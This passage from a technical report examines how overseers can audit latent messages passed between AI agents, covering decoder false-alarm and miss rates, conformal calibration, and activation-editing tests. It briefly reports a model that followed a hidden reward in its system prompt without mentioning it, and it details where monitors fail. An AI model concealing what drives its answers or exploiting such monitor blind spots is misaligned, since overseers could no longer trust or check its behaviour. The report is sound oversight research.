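The receiver used the message's content, even though the message as a whole didn't help. A message about a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and having the right content recovered 5.17 of them. Looking only at the net loss of 1 point would make the message seem to have almost no effect.

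The receiver also did about as well with a message it had produced itself instead of one from another agent. The self-substitution gap was −2.00 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

These figures come from 100 problems with three runs each. The total of −1.00 is a net loss of three answers out of 300, which could easily be chance. The two components are more solid, since both of their 95% intervals exclude zero. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the signs of the components reverse:

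$$+1.67 = +3.96 - 2.29$$

But that is based on 60 problems with two runs each, and the total is two answers out of 120. This reversal is too little evidence for a theory of how larger models use messages.

Small samples make it even harder to show that content has no effect. Zhang and Emu chose ±1 point as the range they would treat as negligible, and none of the intervals they plot for the content gain or the self-substitution gap fits inside it. To see how much data that would take, suppose the true effect is zero and the receiver's success changes with the message on 10% of problems. The 95% interval is narrower than ±1 point only if

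$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.10}{n}} < 0.01$$

which requires about 3,800 independent problems.

The measures based on probabilities need much less data, but they cannot replace accuracy. In some GSM8K runs, the receiver's first token changed a lot with no overall benefit. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose even in runs where the first token hardly changed.

A tester who copies the procedure should also copy its checks for programming errors. If the true message goes into the slot for the other-example message, the content gain must be exactly zero. If the receiver cannot attend to the message, swapping messages must make no difference beyond numerical noise.

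### What a larger audit adds

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, which appeared shortly afterwards, made the same comparison in LatentMAS between true messages and messages from other examples, with 500 questions and five runs for each combination of task and model. The table shows the content gain in percentage points. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Task and model | Zhang and Emu's audit (40 to 100 questions) | Larger audit (500 questions) |
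|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | +5.17 | +1.52 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | −2.29 | 0.00 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | +2.34 | +0.20 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | +1.56 | −0.36 |

Every effect is closer to zero in the larger audit, which concludes that the content gain lies within ±2.8 points for all the Qwen3 models tested. That margin comes from LatentMAS's own reported advantage over agents that write text. Only the gain for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K was clearly above zero.

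New questions could give somewhat different results, because all five runs used the same 500 questions and the statistics reflect only the variation between runs. The GSM8K and ARC-Challenge questions came from public training sets, and if the receiver had memorised some of them, it would have needed a message less.

The results were very different when the receiver lacked a fact it needed. In the same audit's test with made-up names and signal words, the receiver depended entirely on having the right cache. When the cache came from a different example's registry, about 64% of the receiver's answers matched the label correct for that registry, compared with 21 to 23% when the cache contained no relevant answer. So the receiver was using the message's content, even when this made its answer wrong.

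Whether a receiver uses the content of latent messages can depend on the task, so a developer cannot test this once and assume the result holds everywhere. LatentMAS receivers rely on the cache for facts they lack, but barely benefit from its content on arithmetic they can do themselves. Even if a decoder accurately reported the sender's working on an arithmetic problem, an overseer would be wrong to cite that working as the reason for the receiver's answer.

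A receiver that needs a fact does not necessarily get it from the message. Cache-to-Cache showed no detectable transfer on the registry test. KVComm, which passes on only some of the cache's layers, showed partial transfer. Its receiver answered 153 to 165 of 500 questions correctly with the true message and 111 to 117 with a message from another example.

The receiver may be using the content even if changing the message doesn't change its accuracy. Two messages could lead it to answer the same number of questions correctly, but on different questions, or to recommend different suppliers in a task where nobody scores the recommendation. The tester should compare the receiver's answers and actions as well as its score.

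### Answers that follow a substituted fact

The clearest evidence that a receiver uses a message's content comes from changing one of the sender's facts and predicting the receiver's new answer. Gazzaev and colleagues did this with diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. Their sender passes on four vectors of 128 numbers each. In the simplest experiment, the agents have to follow a chain of two to four facts, some of which only the sender is given. They tested 1,000 pairs of examples that gave the receiver the same text but differed in one of the sender's facts.

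The receiver answered correctly 72.9% of the time with the true message, 9.3% with a message from another example and 8.6% with no message. Its accuracy was near chance when zeros, random numbers or its own message replaced the true one. When the researchers substituted a different fact on the sender's side, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases, and in 72.9% it gave the answer that the new fact implied. The receiver's own text had not changed, so the new answer must have come from the message.

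Dream-7B, a larger model, did even better on a task in which one agent requests a code and another looks it up. It scored 100% with the true messages and 9.8% with none, and it always followed a substituted code. It scored 0% with messages from other examples, but the researchers had chosen examples with different answers, so the comparison with no message is fairer.

On the science questions described earlier, the receiver did much worse with a message from a different question (46.8% correct) than with no message (72.6%).

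All of this shows that the receiver uses the content, even though no vector has been translated into words. Gazzaev and colleagues point out that a tester can check whether a message carries a decision-relevant fact by changing where the message comes from and seeing whether the decision changes accordingly. This requires no decoder when the tester can vary the fact, so the experiment is not evidence that any decoder works.

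It is also a favourable case because the researchers trained the channel separately for each task and, in the Dream-7B experiments, explicitly trained the messages to preserve the requested fact or answer. Early attempts to reuse a channel on a different task had no detectable benefit. A cache passed on without such training may contain many facts that the receiver never uses.

### Connecting the reading to the receiver

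Even if a decoder correctly reports pump 4 and the receiver depends on the pump number, the two may rely on different parts of the message. For instance, the Calibrated Latent Reader takes only four layers of the cache as input, and the receiver might get the number from another layer.

Zhang and Emu describe a way to locate the content that the receiver uses. The tester starts with an other-example message, restores one part $C$ of the true message, and measures how far the receiver moves back towards its original answer:

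$$\text{NLD}(C) = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{rest}(C)} - \text{LD}_{\text{oth}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{cur}} - \text{LD}_{\text{oth}}}$$

Here $\text{LD}$ is the difference in log-probability between two answers, which measures how strongly the receiver favours one over the other. The value is near 1 if restoring the part is enough to restore the answer, and near 0 if it makes little difference. If a tester restores exactly the layers and positions that the decoder reads and the value is near 0, the decoder and the receiver are probably relying on different parts of the message.

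With an autoencoder, the tester can go further and edit the reading itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the autoencoder's explanation suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers then edited the plan:

1. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with related words such as "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
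2. They used the reconstructor to turn both the original text $z$ and the edited text $z'$ into vectors, and took the difference, $\Delta = AR(z') - AR(z)$.
3. They added this difference to the model's activation $h$ at the line break, with a strength $\alpha$, and let the model continue:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

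Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text failed on Opus 4.6. It worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. An edit can therefore fail because it was made at the wrong layer, even if the decoder read the activation correctly.

A simpler explanation for the successes is that the edited text contains the word "mouse", so the added vector might make the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere, whether or not it had planned a rhyme.

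A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the explanations at the end of the formula to describe a penalty for even numbers instead of a reward. Adding the resulting vector at that one token increased the share of odd answers more than adding a random vector did. Every answer was still a number, so the edit hadn't simply broken the model.

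The edit contained no instruction to write an odd number, so its effect presumably depended on how the model used the information about rewards. This makes it the more persuasive of the two experiments. However, the model always gave an odd number without the system prompt, so an edit that merely erased the reward would have the same effect as one that turned it into a penalty. A random vector is unlikely to erase anything so specific, so changing "rewarded" to "mentioned" would be a better control. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

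In both experiments, the model that produced the activation also responded to the edit. To adapt this method to latent messages, a tester would change "pump 4" to "pump 2" in the reading, add the resulting difference to the message, and see whether a separate receiver now shuts down pump 2. For comparison, the tester could instead add either a random vector of the same length or the vector from an edit that should not affect the choice, such as changing "worn seal" to "loose bolt".

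If the message is a cache, the tester can edit the sender's activation while the sender runs, so that later layers compute their keys and values from the edited activation. The keys and values from earlier layers will still hold the original fact, which may weaken the edit's effect.

A successful edit doesn't prove that the original reading was true. Adding a vector for pump 2 could push the receiver towards pump 2 even if the message never mentioned pump 4. Removing a detail, for example by changing "pump 4 failed" to "a pump failed", is more informative. If the receiver was relying on the pump's number, it should become less likely to choose pump 4.

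Swapping in the message from a twin episode, where pump 2 really did fail, helps to explain a failed edit:

| Receiver's response to the twin's message | Receiver's response to the edited reading | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to pump 2 | Switches to pump 2 | The receiver uses the pump number, and the edit changes what it uses |
| Switches to pump 2 | No change | The decoder missed the relevant content, the reconstructor cannot rebuild it, or another part of the message still carries the old number |
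| Switches to pump 2 | Becomes more likely to choose pump 4 | The words in the reading do not mean what the overseer takes them to mean |
| No change | No change | The receiver does not use the pump number in this task |
| No change | Switches to pump 2 | The edit added a signal stronger than, or different from, anything in real messages |

The test in the third row would catch the autoencoder that swaps "agree" and "refuse", which a reconstruction score cannot detect. If its reading were edited from "agree" to "refuse", the receiver would act as if the buyer had agreed.

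### A proposal: similar readings should have similar effects

Editing requires a tool that turns text back into vectors, which probes and question-answering readers lack. The test proposed below would work with any decoder, but it is not an established method.

The idea comes from Ritchie and colleagues, who suggest remedying the decoder's dictum with evidence that the arrangement of brain patterns predicts behaviour. In studies they cite, for instance, people classified objects faster when the brain pattern lay further from the classifier's boundary between the two categories. Similarly, two latent messages with the same reading should affect the receiver in the same way.

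The tester gives many messages to one receiver, always with the same public text and question, and records its answer probabilities $P_i$ for each message $i$. The decoder reads the same messages. The tester then calculates

$$\text{unexplained share} = \frac{\text{average } D(P_i, P_j) \text{ over pairs with the same reading}}{\text{average } D(P_i, P_j) \text{ over all pairs}}$$

The result is 0 if messages with the same reading always have the same effect, and about 1 if the readings don't help predict the effect.

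In the parcel locker example, the four codes are equally common. If the receiver always enters the code in the message, $D$ is 1 bit for a pair of messages with different codes and 0 for a pair with the same code, so it averages 0.75 bits over all pairs. Decoder A gets three codes right but reports MIRAT when the code is POBAL. A third of the pairs it gives the same reading have different codes, so its unexplained share is 0.33/0.75, or about 44%. Decoder B always reports MIRAT, so its unexplained share is 100%.

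A high share means the receiver is responding to something the readings leave out. That could be a fact the decoder missed or an accidental feature such as the length of the message. Swapping messages between twins can separate these explanations. Shuffling the readings among the messages, as in a permutation test, shows how low the share could fall by chance.

Messages with different readings may also have the same effect. If messages read as "worn seal" and "loose bolt" lead to the same decision, the receiver may not use the cause, or the decoder may have added a cause that the message doesn't contain. Neither would invalidate the rest of the reading, but the overseer should not cite the cause as a reason for the decision.

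The tester needs to define "the same reading" in advance, because a decoder that words every reading differently would otherwise produce no matching pairs. The tester could compare only the statement relevant to the receiver's choice, such as the pump number. If swapping messages barely changes the receiver's answers, the share is a ratio of two tiny numbers and should not be reported.

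## Error rates, omissions and messages unlike the test set

An overseer who relies on a decoder needs to know how often it will raise a false alarm and how often it will miss a problem. Both rates depend on the decoder, the alarm threshold and how closely real messages resemble the test messages. How likely an alarm is to be correct also depends on how common the problem is. The Calibrated Latent Reader is a useful example because Wang and colleagues measured both kinds of error on caches that one agent had passed to another.

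### Checking a message against the sender's statement

In the synthetic relay, the sender has a private fact about a team, and the public text shows which route goes with which team. The sender's public statement is a single line such as "choose Route B", so anyone with the public text can work out which team would justify that choice. If the cache points to a different team, the message and the statement are inconsistent.

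To produce disagreements, the researchers kept each statement and swapped in the cache from a twin episode. Their audit has four steps:

1. Work out from the public text and the statement how a matching message should answer a set of factual questions about the team.
2. Put those questions to the reader, along with the message.
3. Average the logarithms of the probabilities that the reader gives to the expected answers.
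4. Raise an alarm if the average falls below a threshold.

In symbols, with $k$ questions $q_i$, expected answers $\hat{a}_i$ and message $m$, the agreement score is

$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(\hat{a}_i \mid m, q_i)$$

The reader answered 99.5% of the yes-or-no questions about the private fact correctly. With 16 questions per message and a threshold set for 5% false alarms, the audit detected 93.1% of the substituted messages and raised false alarms on 5.07% of the clean ones. With a threshold set for 1%, it detected 83.9% and raised false alarms on 0.93%.

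A classifier that didn't have access to the statement detected only 4.9% of substituted messages, no more than its false-alarm rate. The substituted caches are normal messages from the same sender, so nothing looks wrong until somebody compares them with the statement.

At the 5% threshold, the audit detected 28.7% of substitutions with one question and 72.8% with four. Further questions help only if the reader's errors on them are partly independent. Because all the questions concern one fact, adding another will eventually help little.

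The audit checks only agreement, so it won't flag a sender that reaches the wrong conclusion and states it consistently. The result also provides little information about the receiver, whose accuracy in this relay rose only from 23.0% without the message to 28.7% with it.

### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

The two thresholds come from conformal calibration, a way of turning a model's scores into decisions with a known error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the general method. For an alarm it works like this:

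1. Collect $n$ clean messages that played no part in training or tuning, one per episode.
2. Compute the agreement score of each and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and take the score in position $\alpha(n+1)$, rounded down, as the threshold. With 1,000 messages and a rate of 5%, that is the 50th lowest.
4. Raise an alarm when a new message scores below the threshold.

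Suppose a new message is clean and comes from the same source as the 1,000. Its score is then equally likely to take any rank among all 1,001 scores. It falls below the threshold only if it ranks among the lowest 50, which has a probability of at most 50/1,001, or just under 5%.

This argument holds even if the reader is poor. In Wang and colleagues' test, the question-only version raised false alarms on 4.33% of clean messages, within the limit, but it detected only 4.3% of substitutions, which makes it useless as a detector. The calibration controls false alarms, while the detection rate depends on how good the reader is. In Angelopoulos and Bates's example of toxic online comments, a filter limited to 10% false alarms caught 70% of the toxic ones, but the method did not guarantee that rate.

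The same ranking can produce a set of possible answers instead of an alarm. For each calibration message, the tester computes a score, which is one minus the probability the decoder gave the right answer. The cut-off is the score in position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, counting from the lowest. In the locker example, with 99 calibration messages and $\alpha$ = 10%, this is the 90th lowest score. If it is 0.85, the set for a new message includes every code with a probability of at least 0.15. A decoder that gives KELVO 0.62, MIRAT 0.21, DUSEN 0.12 and POBAL 0.05 would return "KELVO or MIRAT". Such sets contain the right code at least 90% of the time on average.

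A poor decoder can meet that target by listing nearly every option, so the size of the sets matters too. On the arithmetic models described earlier, the reader picks the final answer from four numbers. Its sets averaged 1.49 numbers and contained the right answer 91.6% of the time. A small neural-network probe reached 92.0%, but its sets averaged 2.16 numbers.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a tester has only one. With 1,000 clean messages and a 5% target, the long-run false-alarm rate will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%. With 100, it could easily be between 1.6% and 9.9%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. Very small sets can also make an alarm impossible, since a 1% threshold needs at least 99 clean messages. HiddenBench, a much smaller set of cases, gave Wang and colleagues only 20 groups for calibration,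 so no message could have triggered an alarm at 1%.

The coverage rate is also an average over all messages. If 90% of messages are short, a decoder whose sets always contain the right answer for short messages and never for long ones meets a 90% target exactly. Wang and colleagues addressed this by calibrating separately for each type of question and reasoning step, which requires enough calibration messages in every group.

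Everything above assumes that the new message and the calibration messages are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. This was true by design in the relay, because one generator wrote all the episodes and the researchers divided them up. The measured 5.07% therefore confirms that the procedure works as the theory predicts, but it is not evidence that the same threshold would give 5% false alarms on messages between agents doing real work.

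### When the problem is rare

Half-and-half test sets make alarms look more reliable than they will be in use. If a share $\pi$ of messages is substituted, the audit detects a share $d$ of those, and it raises false alarms on a share $f$ of the rest, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is substituted. An overseer who checks 100,000 messages can expect roughly the following:

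| | 5% threshold | 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted messages | 100 | 100 |
| Substituted messages detected | 93 | 84 |
| False alarms | 5,065 | 929 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.8% | 8.3% |

More than 98 of every 100 alarms at the 5% threshold will be false. An alarm still raises the chance of a substitution from 0.1% to 1.8%, so an overseer can use it to decide which messages to examine more closely. In this example, the stricter threshold seems better for most overseers because it avoids about 4,100 investigations but misses nine more substitutions. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.08%, and a threshold that strict would probably also lower the detection rate.

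Individual readings have the same problem. The 99.5% accuracy on fact questions comes from a test in which "yes" and "no" were equally common. If the reader is wrong 0.5% of the time, whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no", and the fact is true of only 1 message in 1,000, only about 17% of its "yes" answers will be right.

### Good scores that do not carry over

Wang and colleagues also trained readers to predict, from an arithmetic model's hidden state partway through a problem, whether the model would reach the right answer. This could help choose among several attempts. To create alternatives, they added random noise to the hidden steps, producing 16 variants of each state besides the original. They then estimated each variant's chance of success from 16 continuations.

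Across problems, the readers ranked successes above failures with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.86, but among variants of the same problem, the correlation between predicted and estimated success was only about 0.1. Choosing the variant with the highest predicted success did slightly worse than keeping the original. The best of 90 search methods scored 0.9 percentage points below the 42.3% that the model achieved with no search. Correct answers were often available, since at least one of 16 attempts succeeded on 53.3% of problems.

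They explain the gap by splitting the chance of success $V$ for a state $z$ of problem $x$ into two parts:

$$V(z) = \mu(x) + \nu(z)$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the average for the problem and $\nu(z)$ is the difference this particular state makes. A reader that detects only whether the problem is easy can score very well across problems, but it gives every variant of one problem the same prediction. Similarly, a decoder might identify which senders distrust their suppliers but not which of a sender's five messages expresses the distrust. To show that a decoder can identify the message, a tester has to compare messages from the same episode.

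In the message audit, a simple attention-based probe answered only 71.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 99.5% for the reader, yet it detected more substitutions (97.9% at the 5% threshold). It was also nearly as good as the reader at naming the team (98.0% against 99.3%), which may be what the audit mostly needs. When asked directly whether a message supported the announced route or was consistent with the statement, the reader did no better than guessing, so somebody else had to compare the facts it reported with the route or statement.

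### Content that a reading leaves out

A reading can be true in every statement and still omit what the overseer most needs to know. Scoring each statement will not reveal the omission, because there is no statement to score for a fact the reading left out.

To measure omissions, the tester plants an important kind of fact, such as a password, uses a probe to check that it reached the message, and counts how often the decoder leaves it out. The miss rate is the number of omitted facts divided by the number planted. The tester also runs a matched case without the password to measure how often the decoder mentions one that isn't there. If the decoder answers questions, the tester needs to run the test both with a question about passwords and with a general question about what the message contains, because overseers will not always know what to ask.

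Miss rates can reach 100%, as they did for the hints in Denamganaï's experiment when the autoencoders read the activation just before the answer.

With a miss rate, the overseer can work out what a silent reading is worth. Suppose 10% of messages contain a password, and the decoder never reports one that is absent. If it misses 30% of passwords, the chance that a message with a silent reading contains one is

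$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9} \approx 3.2\%$$

If it misses 80%, the chance is 8.2%, hardly lower than before anyone read the message.

A test with no misses does not show that the rate is zero. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they studied, and gives a rule for the second question. If an event never occurs in $n$ trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about $3/n$. The rule follows from solving

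$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05$$

for $p$. A decoder that finds all of 300 planted passwords could therefore still miss about 1% of them. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 passwords without a single miss.

The trials have to be independent. If the 300 passwords come from 30 episodes, ten in each, and results within an episode have a correlation of 0.2, the design-effect formula makes them equivalent to about 107 independent trials. The limit then rises to about 2.8%. The result also applies only to the kind of content the tester planted. A decoder that always finds a password on its own line may miss one in the middle of a sentence.

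If a decoder scores each item on a fixed list (password, personal data, plan to withhold a result), the tester can limit misses directly through the choice of threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version of conformal calibration that does this. The tester lowers the threshold until the average share of missed items on the calibration messages is slightly below the target. For a target of 10% with 1,000 messages, that share has to be 9.91% or less. Lowering the threshold makes the decoder's list longer and adds false entries, and the guarantee again holds only for messages like the calibration set.

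A miss rate from such a test does not apply to parts of a message that the decoder does not read, or to senders that have adapted to the decoder.

### When real messages differ from the calibration messages

Wang and colleagues tested the reader's answer sets in 32 settings that differed from the calibration conditions in the model that produced the hidden states, the collection of arithmetic problems or the reasoning step. The sets should have contained the right answer 90% of the time. They fell short by more than 2 percentage points in six settings, but never by more than 5. This is reassuring, but the tests used arithmetic models. In the message audit, rewording the yes-or-no questions lowered the reader's accuracy from 99.5% to 88.4%, while its accuracy at naming the team did not change.

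Other systems have failed much more severely after smaller changes. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the model and the task the same and changed only the precision of the numbers inside the model and the temperature, which controls how strongly the model's probabilities favour the most likely answers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, answer sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time did so 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the settings differed, the average over eight small models was 63.9%, and 50.8% for the worst mismatches. On another task, choosing actions on a phone, the average stayed within a few points of the target.

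Changing the temperature can do this. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one 0.6, and the calibrated cut-off is 0.35, so both answers go into the set. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The right answer's probability falls to about 0.31, and it drops out of the set. These results concern a language model's own answers, but many decoders contain a language model with the same settings. Calibrating under every configuration that might occur and keeping the most cautious cut-off restored the target in nearly all cases, but made the sets larger.

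*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) suggests that an overseer would find it hard to tell from the messages alone when a calibration no longer holds. The study followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard statistical checks detected a change in the data for all eight, but the drop in coverage ranged from less than 1% to more than 70%. The size of the detected change was almost unrelated to the size of the drop (a correlation of at most 0.19). A warning that messages have changed is therefore a reason to run a new test on labelled messages, but it cannot replace that test.

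Reweighting can correct for a known change in the mix of messages. If half the calibration messages concern pump rooms but only 5% of real ones do, the tester can give pump-room messages less weight. This works only if the relationship between message and right answer has stayed the same within each topic. Wang and colleagues had to estimate the weights. In their shifted settings, the correction didn't reduce the shortfall, and in some it made the sets about twice as large.

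Brain decoding shows how a change of conditions can affect the choice between decoders. In their review of research on imagined pictures, Zhang and colleagues compiled published results for five decoders trained on brain recordings of people looking at pictures. Human raters compared the outputs, and guessing would have given 50% accuracy. Accuracy was 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points lower for imagined pictures than for seen ones.

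Those figures are not fully comparable because the imagined condition included single words, such as the name of a concept, that had no counterpart among the seen pictures. The last column below excludes the words and averages only the published scores for simple shapes and complex scenes.

| Decoder | Seen | Imagined, all | Imagined, without words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindEye1 | 84.3% | 73.0% | 76.6% |
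| MIRAGE | 84.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% |
| MindEye2 | 83.1% | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 80.1% | 74.0% | 75.5% |
| iCNN | 74.5% | 66.2% | 68.4% |

Without the words, the falls range from about 5 to 26 points, and four of the five decoders lose less than 8. MindEye2 still drops from third place to last. Zhang and colleagues caution that the numbers come from two separate reports, not one controlled experiment. Even so, a developer who used results on seen pictures to choose between MindEye2 and Brain-Diffuser would have picked the wrong one for imagined pictures. Someone choosing a decoder to read a sender's plans should likewise compare the candidates on plans rather than on facts copied from a log, even if the test set is small.

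### What calls for a new test

Given these results, a tester should repeat the main tests on fresh labelled messages after any of the following changes:

- **The sender.** This includes fine-tuning and new standing instructions as well as a new model. If the decoder reads the receiver's activations, changes to the receiver count too.
- **The numerical settings.** Precision, temperature, hardware and batch size (how many inputs the model processes together) can all matter. When Wang and colleagues raised the batch size for one model from 16 to 128, the number of problems on which its answers differed from the official ones fell from 27 to 14.
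- **The format of the message.** Examples are a different number of wordless steps, a new adapter or a different choice of layers.
- **The content.** New topics, languages, message lengths and kinds of fact can all take a decoder outside its calibration set.
- **The questions.** New wording or new answer options can change accuracy, as they did in the message audit.
- **The decoder.** A change to its prompt, threshold or number of samples makes it a different tool.

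A change in how often the problem occurs requires only a new base-rate calculation, provided that the messages are otherwise the same.

The repeat test can be fairly small if it is meant to catch a large drop in coverage. With 200 independent messages, a coverage of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall to 64% but not to 88%.

### Ten items to report

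Overseers can judge whether a test applies to their own messages only if the developer reports how it was done. Zhang and colleagues propose ten items that studies of imagined pictures should report, and looked for them in ten published studies. None reported every applicable item in a form that a reader could fully check. Nine kept recordings from the same episode or session together when splitting the data. None reported the recovery check or the overlap between training and test categories, although researchers could add both from existing data. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a single exploratory pass over reporting practice, not a ranking of quality, and several of the studies predate the concerns behind the list.

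Most of the items carry over to latent messages with little change:

| Item for imagined pictures | Equivalent for latent messages |
|---|---|
| Score with another trial's recording | Score with other-example messages and with twins, and the gain over the floor |
| Results on categories absent from training | Results on topics and kinds of fact absent from training |
| Visual detail and meaning scored separately | Themes scored separately from names, numbers and other details |
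| Vividness of each person's imagery | How strongly each message carries the fact, measured with a probe |
| Recovery check on the generator | Readings produced from the correct intermediate representation, if the decoder has separate parts |
| Clusters in the training pictures and overlap with the test set | Number of templates and topics in training, and their overlap with the test set |
| Number of samples and selection rule fixed in advance | The same, with example readings drawn at random |
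| Splitting and shuffling by episode | The same, with twins and paraphrases kept together |
| Whether the person held, recalled or generated the picture | Whether the sender read the fact, learned it in training or inferred it |
| Whether the eyes were open or closed | Hardware, precision, temperature and batch size in every condition |

Closing the eyes strengthens the same brain rhythm that carries imagined content in EEG, so a decoder can confuse eye closure with imagined content. A decoder of latent messages can make the same kind of mistake if numerical settings differ between the conditions being compared.

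The list was written for experiments in which nobody acts on the decoder's output and no second brain receives the signal. A report on latent messages therefore also needs to give the false-alarm and miss rates (with the number of independent episodes used to estimate each), the base rate the developer assumed, and the evidence that the receiver uses the content.
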